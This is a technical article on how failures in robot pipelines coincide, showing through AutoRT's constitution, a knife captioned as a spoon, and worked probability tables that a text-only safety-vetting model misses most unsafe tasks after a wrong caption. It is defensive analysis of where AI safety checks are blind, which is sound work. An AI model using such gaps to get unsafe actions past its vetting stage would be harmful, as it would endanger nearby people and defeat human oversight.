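# Measuring error dependence between perception, task proposal and safety vetting in robot pipelines

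## The robot pipeline and what counts as a failure at each stage

Some robots take their tasks from a chain of AI models instead of from a person or a fixed program. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, writes a caption describing what the robot's camera shows. A large language model reads the caption and suggests things the robot could do. Another model, or the same one under a different prompt, vets each suggestion, accepting or rejecting it on safety grounds. Whether vetting works as a second safeguard depends on error dependence, the tendency of the stages to fail on the same occasions. If vetting fails mostly in scenes where the caption was already wrong, it adds little protection in the cases that need it.

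Google DeepMind ran a system called AutoRT to collect training data for robots. It is a convenient example because *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., January 2024) includes the system's prompts along with its results.

### How AutoRT chooses a task

An AutoRT robot is a single arm on a wheeled base with a camera on top. It drives to a spot near some objects and takes a picture. The system randomly picks one of three ways to control the arm: a scripted routine that can only pick things up, a learned policy called RT-2, or a human operator working remotely. This choice determines which proposal prompt the language model gets.

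Suppose the robot has stopped at a kitchen counter that holds a mug, a sponge, a napkin, a bag of chips and a small knife with its blade under the napkin. The vision-language model lists the knife as a spoon. This example uses AutoRT's actual prompts.

| Stage | What it reads | What it produces | In the knife scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description | The camera image | Text about the scene and five object names | "Spoon" appears in the object list |
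| Task proposal | The rules, the object names and, except for scripted picks, the scene text | Three tasks for scripted picks, otherwise usually ten | "Pick spoon" |
| Vetting | The rules, the control modes, some worked examples and the proposed tasks | A control mode for each task, or a reason to reject it | Accepted as a scripted pick |

The rules are nine plain-English sentences that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. Three adapt Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Three forbid the robot from interacting with living things, sharp objects and electrical objects. Two describe what the arm cannot do, such as lift anything heavier than a book. The last passes on any instruction from the user. The rule about sharp objects, numbered S2, gives a knife as its example. Both language-model stages receive the whole list.

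Neither the proposal stage nor the vetting stage receives the image. The proposal stage works from the caption. The vetting stage's published prompt has a slot for the proposed tasks but none for the scene text or the object list, so its only information about this counter is the wording of the tasks, which the proposal stage took from the caption. If the caption calls a knife a spoon, S2 won't stop "pick spoon", though it would have stopped "pick knife".

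Vetting from text alone can still catch some perception errors. One worked example in the prompt rejects "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not a real object, so vetting may well reject other invented objects that sound absurd, but an invented spoon on a kitchen counter could pass because it sounds plausible. Vague captions cause a different problem by leaving out details that matter for safety. The sample tasks that Ahn and colleagues print include "Pick up the blue and yellow object", which doesn't indicate whether the object has a sharp edge.

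The narrow prompt also omits details that the caption got right. If the caption mentions someone's hand beside the mug and the proposal is "pick mug", the vetting stage gets no information about the hand. This matters for measurement because a better caption would not fix the omission.

Ahn and colleagues list the link between the scene description and the language model as a possible information bottleneck. They write that hallucinated objects, unfamiliar environments and motion blur can introduce failures and propagate them through the system, but they give no figure for how often this happens. They also expect a small percentage of unsafe tasks to get past vetting, and conclude that the robots need some human supervision.

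### What stands behind the models

AutoRT's remaining safeguards do not depend on the caption. The robot pauses if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold, and anyone nearby can press a physical stop button. Unless barriers close off the workspace, at least one person must keep every robot in line of sight. Staff clear away objects that a robot should not handle, so they should have removed the knife before the robot arrived. When a human operator will carry out the task, the operator checks it first.

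These safeguards would differ in how much they help in the knife scene. Lifting a small knife puts no unusual force on an arm, so a force limit would not stop it. A supervisor who looks at the counter, however, may see a knife whatever the caption says. The vetting stage lacks this kind of redundancy, a check that still works when the caption is wrong.

Each AutoRT supervisor divided their attention among three to five mobile robots, or up to eight when the robots stayed in one place. Over seven months in four office buildings, the system collected about 77,000 episodes, each one an attempt at a task, using 53 robots, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. Human operators carried out 3,060 of the episodes, or about 4%, so the operator's check on the task covered little of the data. Scripted picks made up about 95% (both percentages are own calculations from the published episode counts).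 If the deployed prompts matched the published ones, the language models worked from a few nouns in most of the deployment.

### Three failure events

A *misperception* is a scene description that omits, invents or misstates something that matters for safety. Calling the knife a spoon or leaving it out counts as a misperception, but the mistake of calling a red mug orange does not. What matters for safety depends on the rules in force. Sharpness matters under S2, but a robot built to chop vegetables would need a different list of safety-relevant properties. Describing a spoon as a knife invents a hazard and will probably keep the robot from doing a harmless task. A log should record such errors separately from those that hide a hazard.

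An *unsafe proposal* is a suggested task that would be unsafe if the robot carried it out in the actual scene. To measure the safety of the whole chain, the label therefore has to be based on the scene. A labeller who looks at the counter will mark "pick spoon" as unsafe, but one who reads only the caption and the task will mark it as safe and find nothing wrong with the proposal or vetting stage. Labels based only on the caption and task are useful for assigning blame, since the proposal model did follow its instructions, but they don't count passed-on errors, which reach a later stage because it reads the earlier stage's output.

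A *vetting miss* is an unsafe proposal that the vetting stage accepts. A vetting stage that receives only safe proposals will therefore have no misses, however bad it is at detecting unsafe ones.

The same counter can produce these events in several combinations:

- The caption has the knife right, the proposal is "cut the banana with the knife", and vetting rejects it under S2. The proposal stage failed and vetting caught it.
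- Caption and proposal are the same, but vetting accepts the task. This is a vetting miss that perception had no part in.
- The caption reads "spoon" and the proposal is "move sponge near mug". There is a misperception, and nothing comes of it.
- The caption reads "spoon", the proposal is "pick spoon", and vetting accepts. All three events have occurred, and the later two happened because of the misperception.

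Anyone counting these events must first define a case. AutoRT generates up to ten proposals per scene, then randomly selects one that passed vetting. One caption that misnames a knife can therefore lead to several unsafe proposals, and counting each as separate evidence would give that caption too much weight.

### Rates, and what end-to-end success leaves out

The *marginal failure rate* of a stage is how often it fails over all cases, regardless of what the other stages did. For the scene description, the cases are scenes. For vetting, they are unsafe proposals, because only an unsafe proposal can be wrongly accepted. The *conditional failure rate* is how often a stage fails among the cases in which another stage has failed, such as the share of unsafe proposals following a wrong scene description that vetting accepted. The *joint failure rate* is the share of all cases in which two or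 more stages fail. Under *independence*, the joint rate equals the product of those stages' marginal rates. This comparison makes sense only if all the rates are calculated over the same cases.

For the knife, the relevant rate is the conditional one. A vetting model that rejects any task containing the word "knife" could have a low marginal rate on a test set where most cases name the hazard, yet still accept nearly every dangerous task that follows a wrong caption.

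Multiplying stage rates is still natural, and *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two success rates to approximate the chance that its robot both completes a task and then restores the workspace. The approximation may be reasonable for moving blocks out and back, but it would be a poor default for a vetting stage that takes its nouns from the caption.

An end-to-end figure, such as the share of episodes that succeeded, doesn't show which stages failed. AutoRT's scripted picks succeeded 21% of the time. If the perception stage lists a knife as a spoon and the arm lifts it, the labeller may count the episode as a success because the robot followed the instruction "pick spoon". If the gripper slips, which is more likely at that success rate, the episode is recorded as a failed grasp, and no one has reason to notice that three earlier stages failed too. An incident log with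 few entries doesn't show that vetting works either, because clumsy arms, cleared counters and watchful supervisors can prevent incidents even when the vetting stage does nothing.

Even a direct count of unsafe tasks that vetting accepted combines failures with different causes. Two pipelines might each accept ten unsafe tasks per thousand scenes. In the first, all ten follow a wrong caption, while in the second the vetting model misapplies the rules to correct captions. Rewriting the constitution might fix the second pipeline but would probably do nothing for the first.

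The distinction can be measured in AutoRT because its stages exchange text, which can be logged. Many robots now run on a single vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movement. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that such a model exposes few intermediate representations, so it is hard to tell whether a failure began in perception or in the choice of action. AutoRT's published tests do not take full advantage of the text its stages exchange. Ahn and colleagues labelled a sample of 259 proposed tasks and also compared prompts with and without the constitution, but they published no count of wrong captions with either test.

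### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

AutoRT is an early system, and Google DeepMind's robot models have gone through several generations since. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest in November 2026. The arrangement in which a planner and its checker work from one shared description is still in use, although newer models have replaced the ones AutoRT used.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots with a language-model planner. The planner and the guard both read a semantic map, a graph of the places and objects the robot has detected. The guard's language model turns general safety rules into formal constraints for that map, and a separate algorithm enforces them on the plan. The enforcement has a proof, but it covers only the constraints that the language model wrote. In one demonstration,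 the guard produced no constraint about a person until the person appeared in the map. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as a limitation, and write that fixing it would require safeguards on perception.

PerceptTwin, which builds a simulation from a robot's map and tries out plans in it, has the same dependence. Both the planner and the judge, a GPT-5 model, read text derived from the map. In one scenario, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) relabelled a plastic toy as a bomb, and the judge warned of an imminent explosion. This error, the reverse of the one in the knife scene, made the judge too cautious. But the verdict still followed the label, and there is little reason to expect a judge to do better when the label makes a dangerous thing sound harmless.

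*RoboGene* (2026) also proposes tasks and then checks them, but its tasks are for robot training data. A language model drafts the tasks, and separate evaluators criticise each draft for plausibility, novelty and the use of objects outside an assigned list. None of them checks for harm, and an object check of this kind is only as reliable as the list.

Other recent data-collection systems have no vetting stage to measure. RADAR uses a vision-language model to list the objects in view, treats the list as a hard constraint on planning, and has a model judge success from an image afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe no safety check on the task before the arm moves. PlayWorld, which can run unattended for up to eight hours, proposes tasks straight from the camera image. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe its safety filter as limits on the joints and the workspace, plus a prompt to retrieve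 objects that drift out of reach, none of which distinguishes a knife from a spoon.

The obvious remedy is to give the vetting model the camera image. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge from an image whether one proposed action is risky, separately from the model that proposed it. Their standard example is watering a plant that stands above a power strip. The text "water the plant" is harmless, and the hazard is visible only in the image. A vetting model with access to the image might detect that the "spoon" has a blade.

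Google's newer systems also work from images, but one model may interpret the scene, direct the work and enforce the safety rules. The model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, from Google DeepMind (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. A companion benchmark from Google DeepMind (2026), ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether such a model refuses unsafe calls to the action model it directs and asks for human help when unsure. Using one model for all three roles removes the caption as a bottleneck, but if that model mistakes the knife for a spoon, there may be no separate component to catch the error. The model card for a related on-device model, also from Google DeepMind (2026), recommends adding low-level controllers and hardware safety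 mechanisms as further layers.

A vetting stage that has access to the image can still miss risks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of September 2025 on recognising injury risks. Accuracy was lower on video than on written scenarios, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Those models are now several generations old. More recently, Choi and colleagues tested eleven general-purpose open models on their real-world images, and none reached 50% accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether an action was risky. A vetting model that reads the image doesn't depend on the caption's wording, but its image usually comes from the same camera, so a blade hidden under a napkin is hidden from both models.

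## Rates and formulas for failures that occur together

An unsafe task can reach the robot after a wrong scene description or after a correct one. The chain rule of probability gives the rate for each route by multiplying the probability of each step given the steps before it, and the two rates add up to the total. For simplicity, suppose the pipeline proposes one task per scene, so that each scene is one case.

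### The chain rule on 1,000 scenes

Write M for a misperception, U for an unsafe proposal and V for a vetting miss. The rate at which unsafe tasks reach the robot is then

P(unsafe task accepted) = P(M) · P(U | M) · P(V | U, M) + P(not M) · P(U | not M) · P(V | U, not M)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, among unsafe proposals that follow a misperception, P(V | U, M) is the share that vetting accepts. The formula holds for any pipeline, whether or not the errors are independent, because each factor counts only the cases in which the earlier failures occurred.

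Here is an invented example. The perception stage misdescribes 100 of 1,000 scenes.

| Scene description | Scenes | Unsafe proposals | Vetting misses | Misses as a share of all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 30 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Right | 900 | 36 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 66 | 21 | 2.1% |

In the formula, the first route contributes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018 and the second contributes 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.083 ≈ 0.003, for a total of 0.021, or 2.1%.

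Now suppose the developers tested vetting only on correctly described scenes, perhaps because they wrote the test captions by hand. They would find that vetting misses 3 of 36 unsafe proposals, or about 8%. If they applied that rate to all 66 unsafe proposals, they would predict 5.5 accepted unsafe tasks per 1,000 scenes, or 0.55%. The true rate is almost four times as high. Their 8% measurement is correct for correctly described scenes, but vetting misses 60% of unsafe proposals after a wrong caption. If they had also tested the proposal stage only on handwritten captions, they would have found 4% of proposals unsafe and predicted that just 0.33% of scenes lead to an accepted unsafe task.

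Multiplying the rate of unsafe proposals by vetting's pooled miss rate gives the right total without accounting for dependence, as long as the mix of scenes stays the same. Vetting misses 21 of the 66 unsafe proposals, or 32%, and 6.6% × 32% gives the same 2.1%. If the robot moves to a dimmer building where misperceptions double to 200 per 1,000 scenes and every conditional rate stays the same, the chain rule gives 3.9%. The pooled miss rate would predict 2.9%, even with an updated count of unsafe proposals.

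The split also helps developers decide what to fix. Only a tenth of scenes are misperceived, but they lead to 18 of the 21 accepted unsafe tasks. Halving the vetting miss rate on correctly described scenes would prevent 1.5 unsafe tasks per 1,000 scenes, while halving the misperception rate would prevent about 9. The second figure would be too high if the remaining misperceptions were more dangerous than the eliminated ones, which could happen if developers fix the easy ones first.

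### Two stages at a time

To compare perception and vetting over the same cases, take the 66 unsafe proposals.

| Scene description | Vetting missed | Vetting caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Right | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | 21 | 45 | 66 |

Over these cases, the description is wrong 45% of the time (p₁) and vetting misses 32% of the time (p₂). If the two failures were independent, they would occur together at the product of these rates, 14.5%, or in between 9 and 10 of the 66 proposals. They actually occur together in 18, or 27%.

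A correlation coefficient can express the gap. Give each stage a variable that equals 1 when the stage fails and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two variables is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each is √(p(1−p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranged, that becomes

joint = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap there would be if the stages were independent, and the second is the overlap that dependence adds. In the example, ρ is 0.55 and the two terms are 14.5% and 12.8%. A negative ρ would mean vetting does better than usual after a wrong description, which could happen if wrong descriptions tend to sound odd and vetting rejects odd tasks.

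The marginal rates by themselves leave the joint rate open within a range known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper bound holds because two failures cannot coincide more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound is above zero only when the two rates sum to more than 100%, because the failures must then overlap by at least the excess. For the 66 proposals, the range is 0 to 32%.

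*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula and bounds to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. In its example, one model errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases, but the bounds allow anything up to 5%. Similarly, a developer who has tested two stages separately and has no joint data can guarantee only the upper bound on their joint failure rate, which is the failure rate of the more reliable stage.

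A third way to express the dependence is to divide the joint rate by its value under independence. For the 66 proposals, this ratio is 27% / 14.5%, or 1.9. The ratio also equals the miss rate after a misperception divided by the overall miss rate (60% / 32%), so vetting misses 1.9 times as often after a wrong description as on average.

These numbers can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Across all 1,000 scenes, misperception occurs in 10%, an unsafe task gets through in 2.1%, and both happen in 1.8%, compared with 0.21% under independence. The ratio rises to 8.6 and ρ falls to 0.37, although the pipeline and log are the same. The 8.6 is the product of two ratios: unsafe proposals are 4.5 times as common after a misperception as on average, and vetting then misses them 1.9 times as often. It therefore mostly reflects the proposal stage and would be misleading as a measure of dependence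 between perception and vetting.

### What the measures show and hide

| Measure | Over the 66 proposals | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 27% | How often both stages fail | Whether they overlap more than chance would produce |
| Miss rate after a misperception | 60% | How much protection vetting gives when the description is wrong | How often descriptions are wrong |
| Ratio to independence | 1.9 | How far off it would be to multiply the stage rates | How common the failures are |
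| Correlation ρ | 0.55 | The direction of the dependence and, roughly, its strength | The largest value these failure rates allow |
| Fréchet bounds | 0 to 32% | What the marginal rates permit | Where in the range the pipeline lies |

The ratio measures how dependent the failures are, not how safe the vetting stage is, so a safer stage can have a higher ratio. Suppose a better vetting stage received the same 66 proposals and missed only three, all after a wrong description. It would catch 27 of the 30 dangerous proposals that follow a misperception, where the original caught 12. But its ratio would be 2.2, compared with the original's 1.9, because all three misses follow perception errors. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two failure rates, which is 30/66 for these proposals, so 2.2 is the highest value possible.

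Evidence that vetting backs up perception must therefore start with vetting's miss rate after a misperception and the rate of misperception. The other measures help explain these two rates but can't replace them.

### Why ρ usually cannot reach 1

A correlation of 1 requires the two stages to fail in exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one fails more often than the other. Suppose 10% of cases have a wrong description and 5% have a vetting miss. Even if every vetting miss follows a wrong description, half of the wrong descriptions have no vetting miss, so ρ is below 1.

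The ceiling comes from putting the upper Fréchet bound into the formula for ρ. If p₁ is the larger rate, it is

ρ_max = √( p₂(1−p₁) / (p₁(1−p₂)) )

The maximum correlation is 0.69 for failure rates of 10% and 5%, and 0.30 for rates of 10% and 1%. In the second case, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that every vetting failure occurs on a case perception has already got wrong, although most readers would take 0.30 as weak.

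Data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, discussed in *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024), show how misleading this can be. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died (1%), and of 158 unvaccinated patients, 19 died (12%). That looks like a strong relationship, but ρ (called the phi coefficient in this setting) is only 0.23. The highest value ρ could reach was 0.28, because far more patients were unvaccinated than died (percentages and maximum are own calculations from the published counts). Pohle and colleagues argue that ρ measures how close two events are to being the *same* event, which makes it useful for scoring a classifier against the truth but a poor measure of dependence.

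They recommend other measures, including Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value possible given the marginal rates. For the smallpox data it is 0.83, though with only 21 deaths the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Gorbett and colleagues divide ρ by its maximum, which gives the same number when the dependence is positive. For the 66 proposals, the coefficient is 0.74.

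This fixes the ceiling and is probably the better choice for comparing dependence between pipelines with different failure rates, but it doesn't measure protection. The better vetting stage described above, with three misses that all follow a wrong description, gets the maximum of 1 on Cole's coefficient. Its odds ratio, another measure that Pohle and colleagues consider sound, is infinite. They want a measure to reach its maximum whenever the rarer event occurs only alongside the more common one. That is reasonable for measuring dependence, but a robot's operator also wants to know how often the rarer event occurs.

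### Low correlation with many joint failures

The formula for the joint rate has two terms, and ρ appears in only one of them. The other term, p₁p₂, is large when both stages fail often, so they will often fail together even if their errors are uncorrelated.

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation benchmark that checks whether a vision-language model correctly names the type of obstacle on a route, and whether the movements it predicts for a drone or a four-legged robot reach the goal without a collision. Molmo2-8B, a small open model, got the obstacle wrong on 85.5% of routes and the movement wrong on 71.1%. It got both wrong on 61.4%, close to the 60.8% that independence would give, so ρ is about 0.04. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct got both wrong on 58.7% of routes, slightly below the 59.4% that independence would give, so ρ is about −0.04. All figures except the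 joint failure rates are own calculations from the published percentages.

Hu and colleagues point to Molmo2-8B's high joint failure rate as a sign that wrong obstacle identification coincides with failed action in most cases. It does, but the model's two separate failure rates are so high that both failures must occur together in at least 56.6% of cases (the lower Fréchet bound). Hu and colleagues add that the four outcome categories do not separate causes. The benchmark also has no vetting stage. It tests one model's answers to two questions about a scene, so the results can't show whether a checker would catch a wrong description.

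A ρ that looks modest can also mean a serious problem when failures are rare, because the product p₁p₂ is then tiny and the second term makes up most of the joint rate. With the same rates of 10% and 5% and a ρ of 0.2, the joint rate is 1.8%, against 0.5% under independence. Vetting misses 18% of the unsafe proposals that follow a wrong description and about 3.5% of the rest.

Lowering ρ may therefore reduce joint errors less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using 15 open models and five datasets. They used a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. With one type of probe, average ρ was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for cross-family pairs, but the joint error rate, the share of false claims that both models accepted, fell only from 9.8%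 to 8.9%. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35 but the joint error rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

Higher accuracy reduced joint errors more. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' text answers with the first type of probe, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, even though ρ rose from 0.25 to 0.28. They fell mainly because the p₁p₂ term dropped from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed. A developer who switches to a vetting model from a different company and reports only that the correlation fell therefore hasn't shown that fewer unsafe tasks get through. The comparison is a limited guide to robot pipelines because both models in each pair were given the claim itself, whereas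 a vetting model may have only text that is already wrong.

### Three or more components

The failure rates of two components and their correlation ρ determine exactly how often both fail together, but with three components, the failure rates and the correlation of every pair don't determine how often all three fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a small proof of this. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of scene and three safety checks, A, B and C. The table below shows two ways their failures could be distributed across the scenes.

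| Kind of scene | Checks that fail in system 1 | Checks that fail in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both systems, each check fails in half of scenes and each pair fails together in a quarter, as two independent checks would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. No calculation that uses only pairwise correlations can distinguish the systems, even though all three checks fail together in a quarter of scenes in system 2 and never in system 1.

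The same problem can arise with failure rates other than one half. If three checks each fail in 10% of cases and every pair fails together in 1%, the pairwise correlations are again all zero. Full independence would give a triple failure rate of 0.1%, but the pairwise figures allow any rate from 0 to 1%.

Pairwise correlations average over how often the third component fails when the first two have both failed, so that rate cannot be recovered from them. The chain rule includes it as the last factor. In the robot pipeline, this factor is P(V | U, M), the probability that vetting fails given a misperception and an unsafe proposal. Measuring it requires looking at unsafe proposals that followed misperceptions.

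Chen's June 2026 study also measured how far pairwise correlations fall short in practice. It covered 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and small open models, but left out dedicated reasoning variants. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 competition mathematics problems that every model had attempted.

Chen used the pairwise correlations to predict how often all the language models fail on the same problem. In the standard statistical model Chen used, each language model has a hidden score on each problem and gets the problem wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The hidden scores are correlated through one shared factor, which can be read as the problem's difficulty. When fitted to the average pairwise correlation, the statistical model predicts that all the language models will fail on 2.1% of problems. Giving each pair its own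 correlation raises the prediction to only 2.3%. Chen's explanation is that there are some problems that all the language models get wrong, and that a smooth correlation between pairs gives too little weight to these problems.

The hidden-score correlation is a different quantity from ρ in the two-stage formula. The hidden-score correlation averaged 0.78, while ρ between the right-or-wrong results averaged 0.53. Using 0.53 in the hidden-score model by mistake gives a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake.

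All 67 models failed on only 17 problems, so the 5.2% rate has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make all 67 models appear to fail together, and a few such errors among 17 problems would noticeably inflate the rate. Chen ran a separate test on programming problems, keeping only those whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models in that test failed on 5 of the 63 problems, again more than the pairwise correlations predicted, so bad answer keys are unlikely to explain all the shared failures.

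Shared failures also depended on the answer format. In a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, but none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form. Vetting is closer to multiple choice, since a model can reject a dangerous task for a bad reason and still be counted as right.

Chen's models all answered the same question from the same text, whereas each model in a robot pipeline reads what the previous one wrote, so neither the 5.2% nor the gap of about 2.5 times carries over. The gap was absent for pairs, because the prediction was fitted to pairs, and grew steadily as Chen added models. A three-stage pipeline is near the small end of that range, where the average gap was slight. But the table of three checks shows that a particular trio can be much worse than predicted from its pairs, so it is safer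 to count triple failures directly. In the 1,000-scene example, that count comes from only 30 unsafe proposals, so the 60% miss rate has a wide confidence interval.

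## Why stages fail on the same scenes

In the 1,000-scene example, vetting missed 60% of the unsafe proposals that followed a wrong scene description and 8% of those that followed a correct one. A developer can't tell from the log alone why the stages fail together, but needs to find out in order to reduce the gap, because a fix for one cause may do nothing about another.

### Three sources of dependence

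A single mistake is enough to cause a *passed-on error*. If the caption describes a knife as a spoon, even an excellent vetting model may accept "pick spoon".

A *shared weakness* is a mistake that both models have learned. Suppose the vetting model also receives the camera image, and a folded pocketknife lies on the counter in good light. If both models learned from photographs in which most small metal cases were lighters, both may mistake the knife for a lighter. The vetting model would then make this error even without the caption.

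A *hard scene* would trouble almost any model, because of clutter, glare or a rare object. For example, two models with no training in common could both miss the blade under the napkin because so little of it is visible.

| Source | Pattern in the data | Experiment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed-on error | The accepted task repeats the caption's mistake, and misses are rare when the caption is right | Keep the scene and the vetting model, and change only the caption | Better captions, or a vetting model with its own view of the scene |
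| Shared weakness | Both models make the same specific mistake, even in clear and simple scenes | Keep the scene, and replace one model with a model trained on different data | Models with different training |
| Hard scene | Many models fail under the same conditions, often with different wrong answers | Keep the objects and the models, and change the light or move the napkin | Another viewpoint or sensor, or a rule against acting in such scenes |

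If the vetting model reads only text, as in AutoRT's published design, bad light can affect it only through the caption. A strong link between dim light and vetting misses would then still be a passed-on error, which a correct caption might fix, so it makes sense to change the caption first. Rare objects, by contrast, can cause errors in both stages for separate reasons. A caption model may fail to recognise a mandoline, a kitchen slicer with an exposed blade. Even when the caption names it correctly, the vetting model may accept "pick mandoline" because it mistakes the slicer for a musical instrument.

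Shared weaknesses are hard to distinguish from hard scenes, because a mistake that every available model has learned will remain whichever model is used. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six images on which three separately trained vision-language models gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the image. It attributes the failures to the images rather than to any one model. The six were chosen because all three models failed on them, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

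Identical wrong answers could also point to a shared weakness. Models that can't make out an object and have to guess are more likely to guess alike if training gave them the same expectations. Matching wrong answers to a yes-or-no question aren't evidence of this, since any two wrong answers match. One check is to show a person the same image. If the person can name the object, the image held enough information and the models probably share a weakness; otherwise, the scene is hard.

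### Why varying difficulty is enough

Models that share no learned mistakes will still tend to fail together if some scenes are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the equivalent result for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote.

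In robot terms, imagine a large population of models that could do a job. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn model fails on a scene of type x. Now draw two models independently. On a given type of scene, neither model's failure affects the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all scenes, E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])², it follows that

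P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if almost all scenes are equally difficult. Independence would therefore require a bare table to be as difficult for a robot as a cluttered sink.

Suppose 90% of scenes are easy and 10% are hard.

| | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
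| Share of scenes | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One model fails | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Both models fail | 0.01% | 9% | 0.91% |

If the two models failed independently, both would fail on 0.15% of scenes (3.9% × 3.9%). They fail together six times as often because the same scenes are hard for both. Hard scenes make up a tenth of the total but account for 77% of one model's failures, so when one model fails, the scene is probably hard. The chance that the other model also fails then rises from 3.9% to 23%.

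The failures are independent within the easy scenes and within the hard ones. This suggests sorting the logged scenes by difficulty and measuring dependence separately in each group. If the dependence disappears, differences in difficulty between the groups explain it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems, separating ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Failures were dependent in both groups. The paper's overlap score, which is zero under independence, averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Much of the increase reflects the number of tests, because the score equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, and each problem had about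 twice as many edge-case tests. Converted to ρ, the rise is roughly from 0.68 to 0.77 (own calculation from the published averages). Sorting the inputs into two groups therefore left most of the dependence unexplained. Finer differences in difficulty may account for some of it, but Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the faulty code and found that programs with different failure patterns often had the same underlying fault.

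Eckhardt and Lee's θ can't separate hard scenes from weaknesses the models share, because it depends on both the scene and the population of models. If most models have learned to mistake pocketknives for lighters, θ is high for a well-lit pocketknife, just as it is for a blade under a napkin. Both effects contribute to the variance term.

The formula also gives an average over all pairs that might be drawn. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may never fail on the same input, even if pairs from their population usually do. A developer with two particular models still has to test those two, although knowing how much difficulty varies can help bound their joint failure rate.

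Adding more vetting models and taking a majority vote doesn't always help either. In scenes where θ is above one half, most models fail, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Models that find different scenes hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and covariance replaces variance:

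P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. It is zero if all scenes are equally hard for at least one of the models.

If model A has the failure rates in the table and model B fails on 4% of easy scenes and 3% of hard ones, each fails on 3.9% of scenes overall. They fail together on only 0.13% of scenes, slightly less than the 0.15% expected if their failures were independent. Two models like A would fail together seven times as often as A and B do.

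In a robot, using different sensors for different stages could make the covariance negative, which is less likely when two models share a camera. An infrared depth camera supplies its own light, so it can detect a hand near the mug in the dark, but it may struggle in direct sunlight, where an ordinary camera does well. A vetting stage could also become stricter when the image is dim or cluttered. If it rejected every task in such scenes, it would approve no unsafe tasks where perception is worst, but the robot would get less done.

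There is little evidence of negative correlation in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report a positive correlation in data from the best-known experiment on separately written programs. Another experiment showed a negative correlation, but they call that case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

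Being different is not enough reason to choose a second method. If B failed ten times as often in both kinds of scene, the covariance would still be negative, but A and B would fail together in 1.26% of scenes. Two models of kind A would fail together less often, in 0.91% of scenes.

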